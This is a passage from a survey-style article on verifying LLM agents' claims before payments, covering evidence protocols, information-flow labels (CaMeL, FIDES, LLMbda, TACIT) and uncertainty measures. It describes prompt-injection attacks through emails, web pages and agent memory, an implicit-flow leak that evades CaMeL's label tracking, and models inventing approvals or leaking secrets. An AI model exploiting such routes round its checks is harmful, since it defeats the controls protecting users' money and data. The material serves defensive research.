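All ten were stale evidence, meaning a true record of something that later changed. In five cases, tests had passed, somebody changed the code, and the tests then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had overwritten a file and cited the first version. The receiver correctly concluded that the event had happened. But a claim in this protocol states only that something happened, and the sender chooses which records to show, so the receiver can't rule out a later change from the evidence.

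Accepting only 1.4 percent of the lies is impressive, but Ghosh designed the protocol, the kinds of lies and the benchmark. The benchmark also shaped the protocol. The receiver accepted 23 of 687 lies on the benchmark's first version, and Ghosh fixed the causes of 13 before the final run. New kinds of lies might therefore get through more often. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 lies, but those protocols mostly check who sent a message or authorized a purchase, and Ghosh modeled them from their specifications instead of running their software. Ghosh also reports unfavorable results. Two of the four predictions Ghosh wrote down beforehand failed. One was that the receiver would accept no lies, and the other was that it would prove at least 99 percent of honest, well-supported claims, when it proved 76 of 78.

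Stale evidence is a serious problem for refunds. If Alice approves a refund at noon and withdraws the approval at one, the noon record is still authentic at two. An agent could also send two separate messages that cite the same approval and ask for the same refund. The protocol blocks exact copies of a message but not a new message that repeats the request, so Ghosh recommends giving each request its own identifier. A receiver can also reject evidence older than a set limit. For files, it can compare the recorded fingerprint with the file it has to check that the file hasn't changed since. Ghosh has designed a stronger remedy for a later version, in which the sender must include every record from the cited event up to the moment of sending, so that it can't leave out a later failure in the same run.

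### Claims that are not lookups

Approvals, test results and table cells suit these designs because a program can compare them with a record. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format for a wider range of claims, with four types taken from classical Indian theories of knowledge. Each type has its own checking function, which returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

| Claim type | Example from the shop | How a program checks it |
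|---|---|---|
| Measurement | the order cost $84 | fetch the record and compare the field |
| Citation | the returns policy covers cracked lids | fetch the policy and find the quoted text |
| Inference | so this customer is entitled to a refund | apply the stated rule to the stated premises again |
| Analogy | this case resembles one from last month | compute the similarity again |

The first two checks give the same result every time for the same source. The other two do so only if the program running them is predictable, such as a rule engine. If a language model runs them, an auditor can see its inputs and repeat the check, but may get a different answer. "Verified" also covers very different amounts of support. For an analogy without a recorded similarity score, it means only that the calculation ran, so two quite dissimilar cases would pass. Kadaboina assumes that sources are honest,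 and the paper's experiment tested language models as code reviewers, not the protocol.

Even an accurate quotation can be used to support the wrong number. The financial checker in *FinVerify* (2026) discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the figure it should support, and it abstains if required evidence is missing. This filters out invented quotes. But the model also records the period and unit of each figure, so it might still use a real 2024 figure to answer a question about 2025.

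*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to judging an agent's finished work. The paper's system is called Sauron. In it, a model investigates what the agent did and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate component fetches the source and checks the claim, and only checked claims can support a verdict. Code compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, such as the reason a report gives for overspending, another model checks it, seeing only the claim and the cited passage.

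Sauron caught 97 percent of the faults that Sanayei and colleagues planted in agents' work and raised false alarms on 2 percent of clean examples. Its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.96. The score fell by 0.03 without the claim checks and by 0.15 without access to the record of the agent's actions. A good investigator with access to the right records therefore seems to matter more here than checking each claim again. The result may not carry over to payments, where the check has to stop dishonest proposals as well as correct careless ones.

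### Where the trust goes

Zhou and colleagues, Ren and Ghosh all remove the model from the trusted base, but something else has to take its place:

| Design | What must be correct | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Language-Based Agent Control | the compiler, the library that hides the constructor, the database | a DBLP entry with the wrong year |
| EG-VAR | Lean, the table tools, the lifts | a population of 12 for Egypt |
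| Proof-Carrying Messages | the signer, the executors, the people who approve | a test result from before the last change |

This is usually a good trade. Unlike a language model, a lookup function is short, behaves the same way each time and can have its own tests. But the new trusted parts attract attackers. Anyone who steals the signer's key can create an approval from Alice that every receiver accepts. And in EG-VAR, the formal goal must match the question, but Lean can't check that it does.

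A record of an action also differs from its result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has each check specify whether the log of the agent's tool calls is enough or the verifier must look at the actual outcome. The log is enough to verify the claim "the agent requested a refund of $84". But to verify "the customer received $84", the shop needs to ask the payment provider, since the transfer may have failed after the request.

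One way to keep readers from overestimating a verified value is to store its limits with it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes that each claim list its assumptions and what it doesn't establish. For the refund, that might look like this:

```
VerifiedApproval {
  event:       M. Ortiz approved a refund of $84 on order 48213 at 14:05
  mechanism:   an entry in the approvals log
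  assumption:  only employees can write to the log
  limitation:  does not show that the approval still stands
}
```

The compiler can't test the last two lines, but a programmer who reads them while writing the payment function has a reason to check for withdrawn approvals just before sending the money.

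## The case for labels that follow unverified data

A `VerifiedApproval` shows that a value passed a check when a function created it. But agents usually go on to summarize, merge and rephrase their data, and any of these steps can drop the phrase that showed where a claim came from. The proposals in this group therefore have the program record whether each value depends on anything unverified, and pass that record on to everything it computes from the value. A guess then stays marked as unverified even after a model rephrases it, and a payment function can reject it many steps later.

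An agent's long-term memory shows why one check isn't enough. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page contains the words "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup", and a model condenses the page into a note that begins "user workflow memory". The note has no suspicious wording for a filter to catch, but it presents a stranger's instruction as the user's own habit. In one set of tests, at least 95.8 percent of the notes that models wrote disguised the source this way when the prompt didn't ask them to track sources. Xu and colleagues propose storing the source outside the note, where the model can't edit it, and giving each claim no more authority than its least trusted source. No unauthorized high-risk action got past this rule in their tests, provided that the recorded sources were correct.

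### Trusted and untrusted

An integrity label is a mark that travels with data and records whether its source is trusted. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and a rule for combining them, called the join and written ⊔:

```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

Labels with an order and a rule like this form a lattice, which Dorothy Denning applied to information flow in 1976. The sum of two numbers gets the join of their labels. When a model writes a reply, the reply gets the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, because nobody can tell for certain which parts influenced it.

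Suppose the customer with the cracked lid writes "I paid $96 and want it all back", although the order cost $84. The shop's system transforms the amount three times before it reaches the payment function:

```
email = read_inbox()                      // U   "I paid $96 and want it all back"
note  = summarize(email)                  // U   "Customer is owed $96"
case  = merge(note, postage_table)        // U   { owed: 96, postage: 15 }, since U ⊔ T = U
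total = case.owed + case.postage          // U   111
issue_refund("48213", total, approval)    // blocked: the amount must be T
```

The summary states the customer's claim as fact. By the last line, the amount is an ordinary integer under the 200-dollar limit, and only the label shows that it depends on the email.

The decision to call a function has a label too. If a model reads the email and then decides to pay, the email may have caused the payment even if every argument came from the database. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore define a rule for consequential actions that covers both:

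```
label(decision) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(argument n) = T
```

### Raising a label on purpose

The rule would also block the correct refund. The order number comes from the customer's ticket, so it is untrusted, and so is any price the program looks up with it. The program therefore needs a way to raise a label, which is called endorsement. Endorsement is an explicit step in the code, so a reviewer can find it and the program can log it.

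```
match endorse_order(ticket.order_id, customer) {      // checks ownership, writes a log entry
  Some(o) => issue_refund(o, lookup_price(o), find_approval(o))
  None    => ask_a_person()
}
```

Here `endorse_order` checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The endorsement has to cover the yes-or-no outcome as well as the number, because the program branches on that outcome. The program then uses the trusted price of 84, not the customer's 96. The hidden constructors in the previous section also let only chosen functions promote a value.

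An endorsement that is too broad can authorize the wrong action. Xu and colleagues tie each endorsement to a user, a target, a type of risk and a scope, which may include an expiry time or a limit on the amount. Confirming a payment to one account therefore can't authorize a payment to another.

People can also endorse data, which may take less effort than approving actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten tasks after asking once, instead of asking for approval ten times. This saves time only if the user reads the whole email before endorsing it.

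Costa and colleagues also describe an automatic form based on types. A Boolean answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker can't hide an instruction in it. A program might therefore accept a Boolean that a model extracted from an untrusted email, but reject free text from the same email. This works well against hidden instructions, but less well against wrong answers. If the question is "Did an employee approve this refund?", a wrong answer is enough to make the program pay the refund.

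### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, the defense against hidden instructions that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2025, divides the work between two models. A planner receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

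As in Meijer's design, a hidden instruction can't add a step to the plan, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it can change a value the quarantined model returns. Separating the models therefore protects the decision to issue a refund, while protecting the amount depends on the tags and policies. Zhou and colleagues treat the two-model design as one of several uses of labels. Their system even lets the quarantined model call tools, since labels limit what it can do after reading untrusted data.

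With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5 and 81.4 percent of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, according to its published results, which Odersky and colleagues reproduce. One of 963 attacks succeeded. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) later adapted the design to agents that operate a computer, but without the data policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to groups of agents and points out that every tool needs a schema for what it returns, because the planner writes code to process a tool's output before seeing any. The benchmarks' standard tool descriptions had no such schemas.

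In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and doesn't need a complete plan in advance. If a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the contents, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

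The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents completed with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when nobody attacked them:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent without checks followed 152 hidden instructions, and FIDES with its checks off followed 21. With checks on, neither followed any. The stronger reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

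For the refund problem, these figures are probably too favorable. The policies in the experiment mostly checked whether the decision to act was trusted, and allowed untrusted values as arguments. A refund of 111 dollars could have passed if the planner had decided to pay without reading the email. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too, but that would block more tasks.

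Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, improves on FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies so it can choose steps the policies allow. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent without labels that asked for approval before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent).

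Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES is also available to developers as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, which records the labels and the policy decision for every call. By default, the framework treats unlabelled data from a tool as trusted. The opposite default would be safer for a payment system, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would want it.

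### Noninterference

A label is reliable only if no untrusted influence can reach a value labeled T. The formal version of this requirement is called noninterference. If two runs start with the same trusted data, their trusted results must also be the same, however much the untrusted data differs:

```
if  input₁ =T input₂   then   run(input₁) =T run(input₂)

a =T b   means that a and b agree on everything labeled T
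```

In the refund program, someone could change the customer's $96 to $9,600, and every trusted value would have to stay as it was.

This is harder to achieve than the join rule suggests. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show how a secret bank balance can escape CaMeL's tracking. Code with the same structure would let an email decide a refund:

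```
skip = true                                    // T
pay  = true                                    // T
if email_claims_approval: skip = false         // skip is now U
if skip: pay = false                           // does not run, so pay stays T
if pay: issue_refund("48213", 84, approval)    // allowed, though the email decided it
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that runs. Here the email affects `pay` by preventing a branch from running, so `pay` keeps its trusted label. Few planners would write this code by accident, but a guarantee has to cover it. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after an error. The loop is ordinary Python that CaMeL doesn't track, so an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from whether each attempt failed, and repeat this until they had the whole secret.

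Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label. The only thing a program can change is its conversation with the model. The interpreter stops any program that adds to a trusted conversation inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. They prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run.

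Unlike the simple formula, the theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results, because models choose their words partly by chance. It also lets untrusted data affect whether a program finishes, since a blocked payment stops the program. The distance between the two distributions of trusted results is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. If both runs always finish, the two distributions must be identical.

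Lean has checked these proofs, which apply to the interpreter that calls the model rather than to a simplified description of the interpreter. A further theorem shows that if the model's replies are independent samples, the interpreter's results occur with the probabilities given by the language's definition. Like the proof by Zhou and colleagues, the noninterference proofs hold whatever the model writes.

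Garby and colleagues can still prove that no secret leaks because of an endorsement, but not that the endorsed value deserved to be trusted. The shop's guarantee therefore depends on `endorse_order` being correct.

### Keeping secrets with Scala's types

CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda track labels while a program runs. In the system that Odersky and colleagues built, called TACIT, the Scala compiler does the comparable work before the program runs. It tracks capabilities, which are program values that grant permission to do something, such as write to a file. A function's type lists the capabilities it may use, and this list is its capture set:

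```
String ->{f} Unit     // may use the file f
String -> Int         // pure: may use no capabilities
```

Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents with the `map` method, but `map` accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again.

```
secret.map(s => s.length)      // accepted: the result is Classified[Int]
secret.map(s => f.write(s))    // rejected: the function uses f
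```

If the agent prints a classified value, the model receives only asterisks, but the user sees the contents. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. When the user tried to extract secrets without the wrapper in place, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 of 11.

Writing typed Scala instead of ordinary tool calls had little effect on task completion. The first two columns show customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, and the third shows software repairs from SWE-bench Lite.

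| Model | Airline, tool calls → Scala | Retail, tool calls → Scala | Repairs, tool calls → Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | not tested |

LACUNA's 14-point loss on τ²-bench therefore probably comes from its own design or the model, not from Scala itself.

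TACIT mainly protects secrecy, meaning that private data doesn't get out. The refund needs integrity, meaning that doubtful data doesn't get in, and Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong results from their goals. But the wrapper would also work in the other direction:

```
class Untrusted[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Untrusted[U]

amount.map(a => a + 15)                                // accepted: still Untrusted[Int]
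issue_refund("48213", amount, approval)                // rejected: found Untrusted[Int]
amount.map(a => issue_refund("48213", a, approval))    // rejected: uses the payment capability
```

The last line shows why `map` must accept only pure functions. Otherwise, code could make the payment from inside the wrapper. The model must also never see the wrapped value, because it could then write a plain `96` in its next program, which the compiler would accept as an ordinary integer.

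### Labels that spread to everything

The main practical objection is that the U label only spreads. After a few steps, nearly everything depends on something untrusted, and the program either blocks useful work or asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. This problem, which researchers call label creep, explains why the ordinary agent's score on Slack tasks fell from 93.3 to 20 percent when Costa and colleagues turned on the checks.

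Better design can slow the spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents carrying out tasks of 20 tool calls, without using real models. Their labels marked sensitive rather than unverified data, but spread by the same rule. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls affected by the label was about 5 percentage points higher when every message went through a central coordinator than in an ideal layout. Connecting agents directly reduced the spread, as did giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents. But even the ideal layout didn't stop it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to lower sensitivity labels, the counterpart of endorsement.

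More precise tracking can help too. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 percent of episodes. In a different test, *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no untrusted data had reached the action, and missed 23 of 40 cases where the data influenced the action only through a decision. The paper's own tracker raised one false alarm and missed three cases. Such estimates make labels more useful, but they give up the certainty that labels were meant to provide.

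Endorsement is the most direct way to deal with label creep. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. When Randori couldn't endorse anything, its score fell from 36 to 30 with GPT-5.2 and from 31 to 26 with another model. The 48 runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

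Endorsement allowed two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's planner writes the endorsements before it reads any outside data, so it had marked the file as trusted without seeing what was in it. A development team would do better to have its programmers write the endorsements and let the model only call them.

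### Trusted and still wrong

The other objection is that T describes where a value came from, and even good sources contain errors. The price table, for example, may be out of date. The labels can also be crude. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a GitHub server that supplies data to agents labels everything in a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a stranger's text there.

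A more serious problem for the refund is that the model itself can be wrong. In FIDES, a reply gets its label from the prompt, so if a planner that has seen only trusted data invents the approver "M. Ortiz", the name is labeled trusted. In a similar case from Costa and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without ever reading the untrusted transaction descriptions. The labels were correct throughout. Kolluri and colleagues state that labels can replace human approval as a defense against attackers, but not against a model's own mistakes.

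The shop could treat the model as one more untrusted source. Every argument the model writes would start as U, and only code that copies a value from a record, or endorses it after a check, could produce a T. U would then mean "unverified" instead of "open to attack", and "M. Ortiz" would stay untrusted until `find_approval` found a matching record. This would require many more endorsements. The rule would also have to apply only to arguments, because the decision to call the function also comes from the model and would otherwise be untrusted too.

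Mistakes in the records call for a different remedy. In place of T and U, a label can be the set of sources that contributed to a value, which Costa and colleagues describe as an alternative lattice. Combining two values then means taking the union of their sets:

```
price + postage = 99     sources: {price_table, postage_table}
```

If the shop learns that its price table was wrong on Tuesday, it can find every refund that depended on the table. It may not get the money back, but it can correct the table and contact the affected customers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly recommends that when new evidence contradicts a claim in an agent's memory, the system should invalidate the claim and trace the later claims and actions that relied on it.

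## The case for measuring uncertainty and passing it on

Labels and option types do not show degrees of uncertainty. People who want programs to measure uncertainty argue that an interface discards information if it reports only the chosen value or only a tag.

The best argument for passing uncertainty on is that a decision depends on how doubtful the answer is, which the model's probabilities show, and how serious a mistake would be, which depends on the code that uses the answer. A probability of 90 percent may be enough to send a 5-dollar voucher, but not to refund 8,400 dollars. If the model has to pick between "found" and "unknown" in advance, it applies one cutoff to both payments, whereas returning a probability lets each function apply its own.

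### Confidence laundering

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for one way that agent systems lose track of uncertainty. An uncertain decision is turned into a well-formed tool call or JSON field, and the next component relies on it more than it should because of its form.

Before a model commits to an output, it spreads probability over several candidates, and the interface passes on only the winner. Suppose a customer has three recent orders and writes "my order arrived broken". The probabilities below come from an example in the paper about choosing a search query:

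| Order | Firm choice | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 48213 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 48190 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 47755 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Both models ask for a refund on order 48213, although the second is more likely to be wrong than right. No later check can separate the two cases if it sees only the output:

```
pick(firm choice) = pick(near-tie) = "48213"
so  check(pick(firm choice)) = check(pick(near-tie))     for every function "check"
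```

So no check can recover the doubt from the output alone, but one that consults another source might still resolve it. For example, a database lookup might show that only one of the three orders contained anything breakable, which would settle the question without any probabilities.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's uncertainty a second component can recover. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a web search, read the results and answered. They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers spread over many groups, they counted the question as uncertain for this model. A predictor then used what the model passed on to guess whether each question was uncertain. The predictor's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random uncertain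 question above a random certain one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and one uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Small classifiers called probes could also predict the model's uncertainty when trained on its hidden state, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Probes did better on later layers of the network. The dataset's difficulty ratings could not substitute for measuring uncertainty, since the model was highly uncertain on 78 percent of the easy questions and 77 percent of the hard ones.

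The experiment supports the claim that a bare answer hides doubt, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79 percent of the questions in the difficulty analysis were highly uncertain. If the predictor faced a similar mix, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as using the description in words. The prompt also told the agent to give its best answer even when the evidence was incomplete, so the test didn't compare these signals with letting the agent answer "unknown". Uncertainty also isn't the same as error, because a model can give the same false answer 20 times.

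In another comparison, Shi and colleagues gave downstream models the same kind of input with and without an uncertainty signal. Every model they tested was less overconfident with the signal, but this could also happen if the models became more cautious about all inputs. The paper recommends that future benchmarks measure whether models are cautious about the right inputs, for example by counting how often a component accepts a bad input.

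### What one score leaves out

Shi and colleagues consider a single score insufficient because it gives the amount of doubt but not the cause, and different causes call for different responses. It is also hard to combine over several steps. A score of 0.6 could describe any of these tickets:

| Cause of the doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | the customer has three orders | ask the customer |
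| Evidence is missing | the search found no returns policy | search again |
| Evidence conflicts | the customer writes $96, the database has $84 | check the payment record |
| A tool is unreliable | the database timed out | retry |

Their experiment supports this view less strongly than the table suggests. They classified questions as uncertain by applying a cutoff to a single number, the spread of the 20 answers, so a score equal to that number would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly. The low AUROC therefore shows that the score they tested was poor, not that a single number is inadequate.

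One proposal is to pass part of the first model's hidden state to the second, either as a few extra vectors in its input or as a copy of some of the first model's working memory. This requires access to both models' internals, which commercial services rarely give. It also helps only if the receiver is a model. A payment function can't use a vector of activations, so a refund program needs the cause of the uncertainty in a form that code can read.

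Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, show that even a good score can change its meaning on the way. They define propagation as the movement of an uncertainty signal across a boundary where its scope, form, user or purpose changes. To keep track, they list the context that a signal needs. For a refund it might look like this:

```
signal:    0.9
about:     the wording of the draft reply
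purpose:   deciding whether an employee should review the draft
held in:   the workflow's shared state
whose:     the drafting model's
used by:   the refund program
```

Without the second line, a programmer could easily mistake 0.9 for the probability that the customer is owed a refund. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans a related test of whether scores predict failure better when each is labeled with its type of step, such as a search or a calculation.

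Doubt can also shrink. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, point out that earlier methods add up the uncertainty of every step, so a longer run never looks more certain than a shorter one. But an agent that asks "Which order do you mean?" has less doubt after the reply. They propose a running total that can fall:

```
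total = uncertainty in the request
      + the uncertainty of each ordinary step and its result
      - what each question or lookup reveals about the request
```

This is a conceptual proposal, and the last term is hard to measure. A lookup that returns a wrong record would also lower the total.

### Variables that hold a distribution

Programming-language researchers worked on a similar problem before language models were common. In 2014, James Bornholt, Todd Mytkowicz and Kathryn McKinley proposed `Uncertain<T>`, a type for programs that read noisy sensors. A GPS position is an estimate, but phone software usually passes it to an app as plain coordinates. An app that computes speed from two such positions may calculate a sprinting speed for someone who is walking.

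A variable of type `Uncertain<T>` holds a probability distribution over values of type T. Arithmetic on such variables produces new distributions, and the program keeps a graph of how each one depends on the others. A comparison measures the strength of the evidence that a condition is true. By default, the condition holds if it is more likely true than false, but the programmer can require a higher probability. The program draws random samples from the distribution until it has enough for a statistical test to reach a result.

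Suppose a customer sends a blurry photo of a receipt for a larger order. A model reads the price as 184 dollars with probability 0.7, 134 with probability 0.2 and 194 with probability 0.1. It reads the postage as 15 dollars with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. The shop's agent may refund up to 200 dollars. If the two readings are independent, there are six possible totals:

| Price | Postage | Total | Probability |
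|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 15 | 199 | 0.56 |
| 184 | 20 | 204 | 0.14 |
| 134 | 15 | 149 | 0.16 |
| 134 | 20 | 154 | 0.04 |
| 194 | 15 | 209 | 0.08 |
| 194 | 20 | 214 | 0.02 |

An ordinary program takes the most likely price and postage, gets 199, and finds that the refund is within the limit. The distribution shows a 24 percent chance that it isn't. With `Uncertain<Int>`, the programmer can write three branches:

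```
total = price + postage

if      (total <= 200).Pr(0.95)  then prepare_refund()         // probability 0.76: no
else if (total >  200).Pr(0.95)  then ask_a_manager()          // probability 0.24: no
else                                  ask_for_a_new_photo()    // this branch runs
```

The third branch handles cases where the evidence is too weak for either conclusion. With the default test, the first branch would run because 0.76 is greater than 0.5.

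Facts such as prices fit this type less well than positions do. Even if the total is clearly within the limit, the payment function still needs one amount. Averaging two GPS positions gives a sensible position, but the average of the three possible prices is 175 dollars, which is certainly wrong. Engineers can measure a GPS receiver's error, whereas the 0.7 in this example comes from a language model. If that number is wrong, the error carries into every result calculated from it.

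### Sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction avoids trusting the model's probabilities directly. It returns a set of answers and promises that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate. With α as the accepted error rate, the promise is:

```
P(the correct answer is in the set) >= 1 - α
```

The usual procedure needs past cases with known answers that the shop hasn't used to train the model. For 99 old tickets and an error rate of 10 percent, it works as follows:

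1. For each old ticket, take the probability the model gave to the correct order and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. (In general, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new ticket, return every order whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

The firm choice in the earlier example then gives a set with one order, and the near-tie gives a set with all three. The calling code can act if the set has one order and ask the customer to choose if it has several. KnowNo, a robot system from 2023, used this rule to ask people for help when several plans remained plausible. A set with several orders resembles the `Ambiguous` case of a sum type, except that a tested cutoff, rather than the model, determines which candidates it includes.

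The promise holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off, in which case the sets get larger. But it only covers the average over all tickets, which is too weak for a program that acts only on single-member sets. Suppose 40 of 100 tickets produce a set with one order. The ten permitted misses could all fall among these 40, and then a quarter of the automatic refunds would be for the wrong order.

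The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that every order of arrival for the old tickets and the new one is equally likely. A new product with a different kind of fault would break this assumption, and so would a fraudster who writes tickets to confuse the model.

Agents fit the assumption even less well because their earlier choices determine which situations they meet later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, explains that separate guarantees for each step also combine into a weak overall guarantee. If nothing is known about how the errors relate, the best general bound on the total error rate is the sum of the steps' error rates. As with missing values in the five-step refund, each step would then need an error rate of about 2 percent to keep the total at 10 percent, which here means larger sets and more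 questions.

Conformal methods can also trim a text. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split a model's answer into separate claims, scored each one, and removed those below a cutoff chosen using past answers. The remaining claims are then all correct at the stated rate. An answer with no remaining claims counts as correct, so a developer also has to check how much text is left.

Later work has moved from single answers to whole systems. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method that sets the cutoffs for all stages of a pipeline together, so that one guarantee covers them all. Other methods filter the messages agents send each other, or add a guarantee to a group's final answer. According to the survey, guarantees for full agent runs, in which each step depends on what came before, are still an open problem.

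### How good the numbers are now

All these designs work better with accurate probabilities. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in about 80 percent of the cases where it states 80 percent. Lin and colleagues tested this by having agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, and two carried out simulated household tasks in ALFWorld with a limit of 50. The gaps below are the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

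| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were far too confident late in a run. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit are failing, but the agents' estimates didn't fall to match. Payments also tend to come late in a run. Gemini was the strongest model on the questions but worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B, though its late figure rests on only 13 steps.

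An average over all steps hides this pattern, because early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancel out. Lin and colleagues also tried correcting Qwen2.5-32B's estimates with a formula fitted to other runs. The average error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed.

For deciding when to stop a run, scoring runs that will fail lower than those that will succeed may matter more than calibration. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates of success with a formula that used only the step number. On the household tasks, the step number had an AUROC of about 0.76 for both Qwen and Llama. The agents' stated probabilities had AUROCs of 0.533 for Qwen and 0.293 for Llama, so Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Correcting Llama's estimates removed nearly all of their calibration error, but only by giving almost every run the same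 probability. A perfectly calibrated estimate can therefore be useless for choosing between cases. Gemini's estimates did rank its runs better than the step number, so developers have to test each model on the task they plan to use it for.

The models' confidence in individual steps also gave little warning of errors. In the household runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models reported about 85 percent confidence in that step. At most one in ten of these runs succeeded.

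Even calibrated step scores don't determine the probability that a whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss, so that each succeeds half the time and 0.5 is the right confidence for each. Multiplying gives 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the true probability is 0.5, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is 0. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact formula is:

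```
P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Of the household runs with Qwen, 62 percent had no error in the first 20 steps, but multiplying the success rates of those steps gave 49 percent. A program that multiplies confidence fields filled in by the agents themselves can also get a result that is too high, because the agents can be overconfident.

### Separate fields for separate doubts

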